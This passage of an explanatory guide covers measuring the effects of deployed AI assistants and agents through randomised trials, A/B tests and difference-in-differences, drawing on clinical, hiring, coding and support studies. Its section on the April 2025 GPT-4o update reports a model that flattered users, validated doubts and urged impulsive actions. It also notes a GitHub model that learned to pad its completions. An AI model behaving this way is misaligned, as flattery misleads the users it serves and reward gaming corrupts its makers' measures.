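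Random assignment doesn't fix a poor outcome measure. If a company measures success by the agent's own reports, a trial will give it an unbiased estimate of the effect on reported success, which may differ from the effect on actual success.

### Choosing what to randomise

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Each worker serves as their own comparison | Workers carry over what they learn and may hold tasks back | METR's software developers |
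| Worker | What a worker learns stays in one group | Colleagues share advice, and there are fewer units | Clinicians at Penda Health |
| Workplace | Colleagues can share advice freely | Very few units | All the staff of a clinic |
| Customer or applicant | Many units | They may compete for the same staff or jobs | Applicants for customer service jobs |

For an agent that handles requests on its own, the customer is usually the right unit to randomise. If the company randomised conversations instead, a customer who wrote three times about one overcharge might deal with both the agent and staff, and nobody could tell which had solved the problem.

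An assistant is different because it advises a worker, who may learn from it. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, the share of visits in which an AI assistant initially gave its most serious warning fell from 45% to 35% during a study, probably because clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered it. If Penda had switched the assistant on and off from one patient to the next, clinicians would also have applied what they had learned to patients seen without it, and the measured effect would have shrunk.

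Randomising workers requires more cases, because cases handled by the same worker tend to turn out alike. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases per worker and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases handled by the same worker. Suppose the billing company tests an assistant for its staff, each of whom handles 100 conversations, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 5.95. Instead of 4,200 conversations in each group, the company would need about 25,000, handled by 250 employees.

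Randomising whole clinics would have kept the assistant's advice from reaching the comparison group through colleagues. But Penda has only 16 clinics, and one of them treated 16% of the patients in its later trial. The result would have depended heavily on which group that clinic was assigned to.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of academic training. The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

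*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics, though the reported group sizes add up to 39,579. From January to April 2025, Penda gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits.

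| Type of error | Reduction with the assistant | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

The last column is 1 divided by the difference in error rates, so one diagnostic error avoided in 18.1 visits is a difference of 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, the physicians must have found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the assistant and 29% with it. The same calculation for treatment errors gives about 55% and 48%.

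The physicians saw only the notes, not the patients, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write more down could reduce the apparent errors without changing the care. This is a bigger concern for history-taking than for prescriptions, because a question the clinician asked but didn't record looks the same as one never asked. Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, so using GPT-4.1 alone would have made the assistant look more effective. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

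The study measured the effect of the assistant together with a campaign to get clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with the assistant left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than colleagues without it, whose warnings the software logged but did not display. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the assistant and told each of them how they compared with their peers, after which the effect grew.

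The evidence on patients' health was much weaker. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the assistant's group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

### Did patients get better?

A second trial at Penda made patients' health the primary outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They recorded a treatment failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms within 14 days, needed unplanned care at a higher level in that time, or suffered harm in that time, such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two doctors reviewed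 each reported event. Neither the callers nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant's group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the comparison group. The raw odds of failure (the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure) were slightly higher with the assistant, with an odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, the odds were lower with the assistant, with an odds ratio of 0.77.

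The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the assistant's group but only 9% of those in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% and 13% respectively. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the adjusted and unadjusted results differ in direction, but the uneven distribution could have this effect if failures were more common at clinics that treated a larger share of the assistant's group.

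| Failures | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,200 (2.25%) | 24 of 1,200 (2%) |

The assistant cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but its overall failure rate is higher because two-thirds of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. Penda reduced the problem in the 2025 study by randomising clinicians separately in each clinic.

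The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician. A few clinicians with unusual results could change it noticeably.

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more). They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains quite possible. They conclude in the abstract that the assistant "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than the interval supports. A trial would need about 40,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.77, given the design effect of 1.5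 that they assumed.

The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the assistant. These estimates aren't independent, because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average for all the clinics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 16 separate results would be.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Colleagues in the same clinic could exchange advice, and a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the assistant. Experts rated 92% of the 1,000 red warnings they reviewed from the assistant as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and disregarded 23%. The researchers added no incentives to use the assistant, whereas Penda had campaigned for its use in the earlier study.

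Alastair Denniston, a co-author, also says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own, so even much better decisions may change outcomes only a little. The failure rate supports this, since 98% of the comparison group did well and an assistant that prevented every failure would have helped only 2 patients in 100. This explains why a benefit would be hard to detect, but it isn't evidence that there was one. The low failure rate also limits how much the assistant could help the average patient.

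A future trial could enrol patients who are more likely to get worse, judged by their age or symptoms on arrival. Selecting patients by red warnings would make the groups less comparable, because clinicians with the assistant learn to avoid triggering the warnings. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would be harder still, and could take more than 100,000 patients. Only 31 patients in the main comparison were admitted or died.

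As in the 2025 study, independent experts preferred the records of clinicians who had the assistant. The odds that the experts judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the assistant. The two studies are consistent, but an error count is only a surrogate for patients' health, and the second study does not establish how much health improves when errors fall.

The assistant may still be worth using, because the language model cost about $0.04 per patient and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower in the assistant's group. However, the researchers decided to examine spending only after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

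### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel tested an AI agent that replaces the human interviewer in hiring. Their partner, the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs between March and June 2025 and randomised the 67,056 that were eligible. The agent interviewed applicants by phone, using the same guide as human recruiters, and began by telling them that it was an AI. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

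| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 | – |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.70%) | 3,904 (9.73%) | +12% |
| Started the job | 763 (5.63%) | 2,653 (6.62%) | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 626 (4.62%) | 2,172 (5.42%) | +17% |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all applications, so the 17% rise in retention means that an applicant was more likely to be in the job a month after starting. Among people who started, the share still there after a month was almost the same in both groups, at 82.0% (626/763) in the human group and 81.9% (2,172/2,653) in the AI group. The gain came entirely from more offers and a larger share of those offers leading to a start.

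In the paper, people interviewed by the agent were 6% more likely to stay, counting everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. Chicago Booth's summary, *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, incorrectly applies the 6% only to people who had started.

The unchanged one-month retention rate of 82% is still good for the firm, because the agent's group produced about ten more starts per 1,000 applications and eight more employees after a month. If recruiters had lowered their standards, the additional employees would probably have left sooner than the rest. However, the retention comparison isn't randomised, because the interviewer influenced who started. A month is also short in an industry where, by one US estimate, up to 60% of workers leave each year.

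The agent's interviews covered a median of nine topics, against five for human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the agent drew out more of the information that recruiters need. But the experiment also changed who judged the interviews. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed themselves, while those in the AI group judged applicants the agent had interviewed. Recruiters may be more generous to applicants they haven't had to question. A third group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another judged, would have separated the two explanations. However, generosity alone wouldn't easily explain why a larger share of accepted offers led to applicants starting the job, since that depended on the applicants and the client companies.

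About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of the agent's interviews. These applicants stayed in the agent's group for the analysis, so the gains already reflect these failures.

The results may not fully carry over to a firm that uses the agent for every applicant. During the experiment, recruiters could make an offer to anyone they considered good enough, because the client companies had a steady demand for staff. Where vacancies are limited, an extra offer to one applicant means one fewer for another, so replacing every interviewer with the agent wouldn't raise total offers by 12%.

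The main results don't appear to be the product of selective reporting. For *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) preregistered a public plan, dated March 7, 2025, that listed offers, job starts and retention among nine key outcomes. They didn't name a primary outcome or specify how long after the start they would measure retention. This left some freedom to pick a favourable result, but the one-month period they used is the firm's own standard, and the p-values for all three differences are below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no effect.) A strict correction for nine outcomes would lower the usual threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and the 6% retention gain among people who accepted an offer, with a p-value of 0.036, wouldn't pass. The registry entry, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*,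 also lists a corrected plan uploaded on March 25, more than two weeks after the experiment began.

In the July version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report 12% more offers, more job starts and higher retention. They also report no decline in the hired workers' productivity. Productivity matters more to an employer than whether people stay for a month, but how reassuring this result is depends on how small a decline the data could have revealed.

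People made all the hiring decisions in the experiment, so it doesn't support leaving those decisions to an AI. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established it was safe to leave the final decision to a system.

### Business advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In an earlier trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues tested AI-based advice for entrepreneurs and measured business results directly. Jabarian and Henkel summarise the effects on revenues and profits as uneven.

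An average can hide unevenness like this. Suppose a group of businesses all start with the same profit, and advice raises it by 10% for half of them and lowers it by 10% for the rest. The average effect is zero, so a funder could wrongly conclude that the advice neither helps nor harms. Evaluators can look for such patterns by comparing the randomised groups separately within subgroups, such as businesses that had high profits before the trial and those that had low profits. As with outcome measures, they should choose the subgroups in advance. Even then, they learn only the average effect in each subgroup, not which individual owners the advice helped.

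### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR randomised individual tasks in its trial of AI coding tools. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools, and they recorded their time. Listing the tasks first meant nobody could appear more productive by splitting one task into several.

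Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, though the size of the slowdown is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%, even though the times they had logged themselves showed a slowdown.

Surveys in which workers estimate the time they have saved are therefore poor evidence of actual savings. However, people don't always overestimate AI's benefits. Nearly half of the recruiters at PSG Global Solutions wrongly predicted lower retention among people the agent had interviewed. All the surveyed clinicians with Penda's assistant said it improved their care, and the physicians' ratings also suggested that it did.

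The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to developers who knew their projects very well. METR tried to update the estimate with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) considers unreliable, point to a speedup. Tasks took 18% less time for 10 developers from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

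METR's trial went wrong because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

A fair coin toss can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer holds back those three, even a perfectly run trial will find no saving. That result is correct for the seven submitted tasks but is a poor guide to the developer's work as a whole.

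Some developers in METR's study were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the finished tasks without AI would be easier than those with it, making AI look less useful than it was. Some developers also did other work while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task had taken. METR believes that the developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

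METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, and tasks that participants can't choose. It could also randomise developers, so that each works either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

A company can avoid much of this trouble by running its trial before everyone has the tool. Penda could withhold its assistant from half of its clinicians because it was still introducing that version. Once workers depend on a tool, few will agree to give it up for a study, but a company can still randomly assign them to one of two versions.

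## A/B tests on the users of a deployed assistant

A company that compares two versions of its product in an A/B test doesn't have to persuade anyone to give up a tool, which was the difficulty in METR's second trial. Most users never notice the test, and the company may have thousands of them a day. But companies tend to measure what their software already records, and clicks and ratings are easier to record than solved problems.

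### Planning the test

Suppose the company in the billing example wants to test its agent against its staff. A common way to assign customers is to put each account number through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for that account. Customers with even results get the agent and those with odd results get staff. A returning customer therefore stays in the same group, and staff don't end up handling cases the agent failed to resolve. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a vendor that assigned visitors this way for five months while testing a sales agent on 100 websites. Account numbers are better than browser identifiers, because a customer who switches from a phone to a laptop gets a new browser identifier and may change groups.

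Next, the company fixes its guardrails and its primary outcome, which is again a solved problem with no further contact for 30 days. It then calculates how many customers it needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates the test should be able to tell apart. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 57%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4851 / 0.0009, or about 4,200 per group, as given earlier. If most of the 10,000 monthly conversations come from different customers, recruiting both groups takes about 25 days. The last outcomes arrive 30 days later, so the whole test takes nearly eight weeks.

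The test finishes soonest with an even split. If the company sends only 10% of customers to the agent as a precaution, it needs about 23,000 customers in total, and recruiting them takes ten weeks.

Many companies start with a small test to limit the damage if a new version is bad. Airbnb did this with a redesigned support assistant, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*. In the first stage, with about 1,300 users per group, the share of users who solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +12. In the full test, with about 139,000 sessions per group, the gain was about 1.8 points. Detecting a gain that small can take about 12,000 users per group, so the first stage had little chance of detecting it, and Zhao and colleagues treated the first-stage result as a hint.

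The small stage did reveal large changes in the assistant's replies. The share that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6% to 2.5%. But the share of cases that went to a person hardly changed (8.6% and 8.2%), so counting only the offers would have wrongly suggested a big drop in the staff's workload.

Before the A/B test, the company can run an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. A difference too large to be likely by chance suggests a fault in the assignment or the records. In Tannenbaum's trial, 98 of the 100 websites passed. With the usual 5% threshold, about five would fail by chance, so two failures don't suggest a fault.

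The company should also compare the sizes of the groups. If an even split produces 4,400 customers with staff and 4,050 with the agent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. One possible cause is that the software loses conversations in which the agent crashes, which would remove some of the agent's worst failures from the results.

### Mistakes while the test runs

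A manager who checks the results every morning and stops the test as soon as they look good is more likely to be misled by chance. If the two versions are equally good, a single check at the end has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Stopping at the first significant difference raises that chance to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 25% with twenty. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the company can wait until the planned end or set a stricter threshold at each check (about 1.6% for five checks). It should still stop the test early if an agent is causing serious harm, such as refunding the wrong accounts.

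Early results are especially misleading when the outcome takes 30 days to measure, because a complaint can reveal a failure on day 3 but a success can't be confirmed until day 30. Suppose the agent tells customers to allow ten working days for a refund. If the company counts everyone who hasn't complained yet as a success, the agent will look better than staff for two weeks because its unhappy customers are still waiting. Tannenbaum's plan deducts refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended on September 30, 2026. The paper came out before those 30 days were over, so its revenue figures can't include all the refunds.

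Novelty can also distort a short test. Suppose a new button in a coding assistant raises the number of tasks completed by 8% in a user's first week, 4% in the second, 2% in the third and 1% in the fourth. A one-week test would show a gain of 8% and a four-week test just under 4%, though the lasting effect is probably 1% or less. When people need time to unlearn old habits, a short test understates the effect instead. Evaluators can detect both patterns by plotting the effect against the time since each user first saw the new version. They can also look separately at people who have just joined, since both versions are new to them.

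Users in one group sometimes affect users in the other. If the billing agent takes half of the customers, staff have half as much work, so they answer faster and may solve more problems. The test then compares the agent with an unusually well-staffed support desk and understates the agent's benefit. If the agent passes many difficult cases to the same staff, customers in the staff group wait longer, and the test overstates the agent's benefit. The company could reduce this spillover by giving each group its own team, staffed as it would be in normal operation. Some companies instead switch the whole service between versions from week to week. That works poorly with a 30-day outcome, because a customer who first writes in an agent week may write again in a staff week.

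After collecting the outcomes, the company applies the decision rule it wrote down at the start. The rule should use only the primary outcome, because checking many measures makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the agent solves 58% of problems and staff solve 57%. With 4,200 customers per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +3 points. This doesn't prove that the agent is better, but a company that mainly wants to save money and had decided to tolerate a loss of up to 2 points can launch it.

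### Keeping some users on the old version

An A/B test usually ends when everyone gets the winning version, which leaves no comparison group. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a test at Alibaba of an assistant for support staff, run on 5,940 employees with less than a year in the job. The test lasted four weeks, until February 19, 2024, and Alibaba gave the assistant to all staff the next day. Four weeks is too short to show whether people who learn the job with an assistant are better or worse at it after a year than those who learn without one.

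A long-term holdout group is a small, randomly chosen share of users who stay on the old version for months after launch. If the billing company leaves 5% of its customers with staff, the holdout gains about 500 customers a month. After six months, the company can estimate the agent's effect to within about 1.8 points. That is precise enough to detect that a 3-point advantage has become a disadvantage, but not that it has shrunk to 2 points.

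Holdouts also measure the total effect of a series of updates. Ten updates that each appeared to add half a point may add much less than 5 points together, partly because companies launch the versions that did well in testing partly by chance. However, the company has to maintain an old version, and the holdout group goes without any real improvements. The holdout group should still get fixes for serious faults.

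### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An A/B test can favour a bad version even when it is large and properly randomised. This happened to OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

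OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably increased the sycophancy further.

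Before the launch, OpenAI checked the model in several ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use | Users liked it |

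Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the A/B test in more detail in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and one known internally as HH did best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

None of these measures tracked sycophancy, or whether people benefited from taking the model's advice. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

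Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to weigh good test results against some experts' doubts, and it decided to launch.

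The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

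A bigger test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured users' preference for HH more precisely. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on 0.1% of them would have covered 500,000 people. A longer test might not have helped either, because some people stayed fond of GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI planned to retire the model in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users were using GPT-4o every day.

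The choice of comparison may also have hidden part of the problem. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If GG was also the comparison in the A/B test, the test could only compare HH with a model that already flattered people. A holdout group on an older version would have been a better baseline, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy in both groups.

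Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that researchers instinctively trust measurements over gut feeling and easily mistake a long list of measurements for a complete one. The experts' doubts deserved more weight because they concerned something that none of the tests covered. A vague worry shouldn't always stop a launch, but OpenAI could have had people spend a few days reading a random sample of HH's conversations and counting the replies that praised a bad idea.

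OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### What a return visit means

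Neither OpenAI nor the four employees gave a figure for the increase in return visits. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted, someone who had worked on GPT-4o described a "wow" bump in daily active users. That person was describing the effect of training on user feedback in general, not the test of HH. According to the same report, early versions trained heavily on such feedback barely improved on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. An increase in usage is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more capable.

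OpenAI regards a user's return to ChatGPT as a good sign, whereas a customer who comes back within 30 days counts as a failure for the billing agent. People may return because the last answer was useful, because it was wrong, or because they enjoy the praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to treat usage as a measure of benefit, although it doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

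OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about how much time users spend in ChatGPT than about whether they "leave the product having done what [they] came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It also says it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't describe those measures.

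Two months later, the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But Lambert had found in May that leading people who train model behaviour at AI companies weren't thinking about retention. Both accounts can be true because different people train the model and set the product's targets. If managers choose between versions by how often users return, retention will shape the product even if the trainers didn't intend it to.

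### Tests that looked beyond the first reaction

Some companies have published results for assistants beyond ratings and clicks. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) reports three A/B tests of a support system at the technology company T-Tech. The system carries out a step by itself when a second model predicts with high confidence that the step is right, and otherwise hands the case to an employee. The researchers assigned customers at random and recorded how much time employees spent per customer.

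| Compared with | Customers per group | Length | Employee time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees alone | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 → 139 seconds (−39%) |
| An older scripted chatbot | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 → 105 seconds (−16%) |
| The same system, with an employee confirming the last step | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 → 150 seconds (−20%) |

The paper reports a saving of 25% for the third test, but its averages imply 20%. The automated system averaged 139, 105 and 150 seconds in the three tests, so the mix of cases probably differed between them. Only comparisons within a test are therefore meaningful. Reviewers who didn't know which group a case came from found no significant difference in how correctly the cases had been resolved.

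The system handled 45% of sessions without an employee. That figure can include customers who gave up, because a session counts as automated if the customer doesn't reply before a time limit, and a later message starts a new session. Employee time per customer is a safer measure, since it should include time spent when the same customer returns. But two of the tests lasted only a week, so they would have missed any return visits after that.

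Airbnb's gain of 1.8 points is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues don't define what counts as a user solving the problem alone. If a user's silence counts, the measure has the same weakness as the vendors' definitions of a resolved case. They say the effect on repeat contact was uncertain in the small first stage, but give no figure for it.

A natural measure of a coding assistant is how much of its code users keep. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain report an A/B test by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Both groups used the same model, but one group's agent could search code by meaning as well as by exact text. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code with this tool, and 2.6% more in projects of at least 1,000 files. Without it, follow-up requests that showed dissatisfaction were 2.2% more common. The small average effect on code kept is plausible,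 because many requests don't require searching. But Heule and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and don't say how long code had to remain to count as kept.

GitHub used to optimise Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, for the share of suggestions that developers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour short, simple suggestions. Suppose two models each make 100 suggestions. Developers accept 40 of the first model's, which are 10 characters long, and 25 of the second's, which are 50 characters long. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, but it contributes 400 characters and the second contributes 1,250. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and then keep. It reports that its new model increased this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. GitHub uses A/B tests to decide what to release,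 but it doesn't link the 20% to a particular test or give a margin of error.

A count of characters has the opposite bias, because it favours long suggestions. During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write overlong completions with too many comments, and GitHub had to add a penalty for them. Code that stays in place isn't always good either, since developers may keep a faulty line without noticing the fault.

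Cursor's result also went out of date. In the forum thread *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff explain that they are withdrawing the tool because newer models have become so good at ordinary text search that searching by meaning no longer helps much. The A/B test had measured what the tool added to the models available at the time, so Cursor had to test it again when the models changed.

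## Studying a deployment without randomisation

Many companies never run a trial of the agents they deploy. They offer an agent to whoever wants it, and a year later somebody asks what it achieved. By then, they can only compare the people who chose the agent with those who didn't.

Users and non-users often differ from the start. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where early adopters of AI coding tools had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than other developers before adopting them. Even if the tools had no effect, users would have outperformed non-users by a wide margin.

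Comparing people with their own past avoids this problem, but other things also change over time. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, followed vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Its developers merged 38 pull requests a month in 2023 and an average of 797 a month from January 2025 to June 2026. AI coding tools spread over this period, but demand for programs like vLLM also grew, and the number of monthly contributors rose steadily, by about ten each month. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi acknowledge that without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 21-fold rise in merged pull requests came from AI.

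### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If the billing company's northern office starts using an AI assistant in March and its southern office doesn't, analysts subtract the southern office's change from the northern office's.

| Problems solved per employee per week | February | April | Change |
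|---|---|---|---|
| Northern office (assistant from March) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Southern office (no assistant) | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Difference | 10 | 17 | +7 |

Comparing the offices in April would give an effect of 17, and comparing the northern office with its own past would give 12. Difference-in-differences gives 7, which is the first figure minus the northern office's existing lead of 10, or the second minus the 5 by which the southern office improved without an assistant.

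The estimate is right only if the northern office would also have improved by 5 without the assistant. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, because it concerns something that didn't happen, but analysts can check whether the two offices followed the same trend before March. If the northern office had already been pulling ahead by 2 problems a month, that older trend would account for 4 of the 7. Even if the trends matched perfectly before March, a better manager who arrived in the northern office that same month could still have caused the improvement.

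The answer also depends on whether improvement is measured in problems or in percentages. The southern office improved by 5 problems, or 12.5%. If the northern office would also have improved by 12.5% without the assistant, it would have reached 56.25, and the assistant added 5.75 problems instead of 7. Most of the studies below use percentages.

People rarely all adopt a tool in the same month. In a staggered design, analysts align each person's record to their adoption date and include people who haven't adopted yet in the comparison group. Older versions of the method also compare later adopters with earlier ones, which can badly bias the estimate. Suppose Ana adopted the assistant in January and it is still raising her weekly total by 2 each month. Ben adopts in April and gains 5 within a month. An analyst who compares Ben with Ana subtracts her gain of 2 from his 5 and estimates that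 he gained only 3.

Newer methods avoid this by learning what normal output looks like only from months without the tool. One of them, the imputation method, predicts each person's output in a given month as

predicted output = the person's usual level + that month's shift for everyone.

The effect is the average gap between actual and predicted output after adoption.

### A company told to double its output

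The company that He and colleagues studied sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Conditions for this were unusually good because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and much of its code was new. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of how much each developer used Cursor or Claude Code.

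The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests that month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Output had changed little when the target was announced, but a developer's output rose by about 12%, relative to colleagues in the same month, when they started using AI. It kept rising as they accumulated more AI-written code.

The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

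| Method | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
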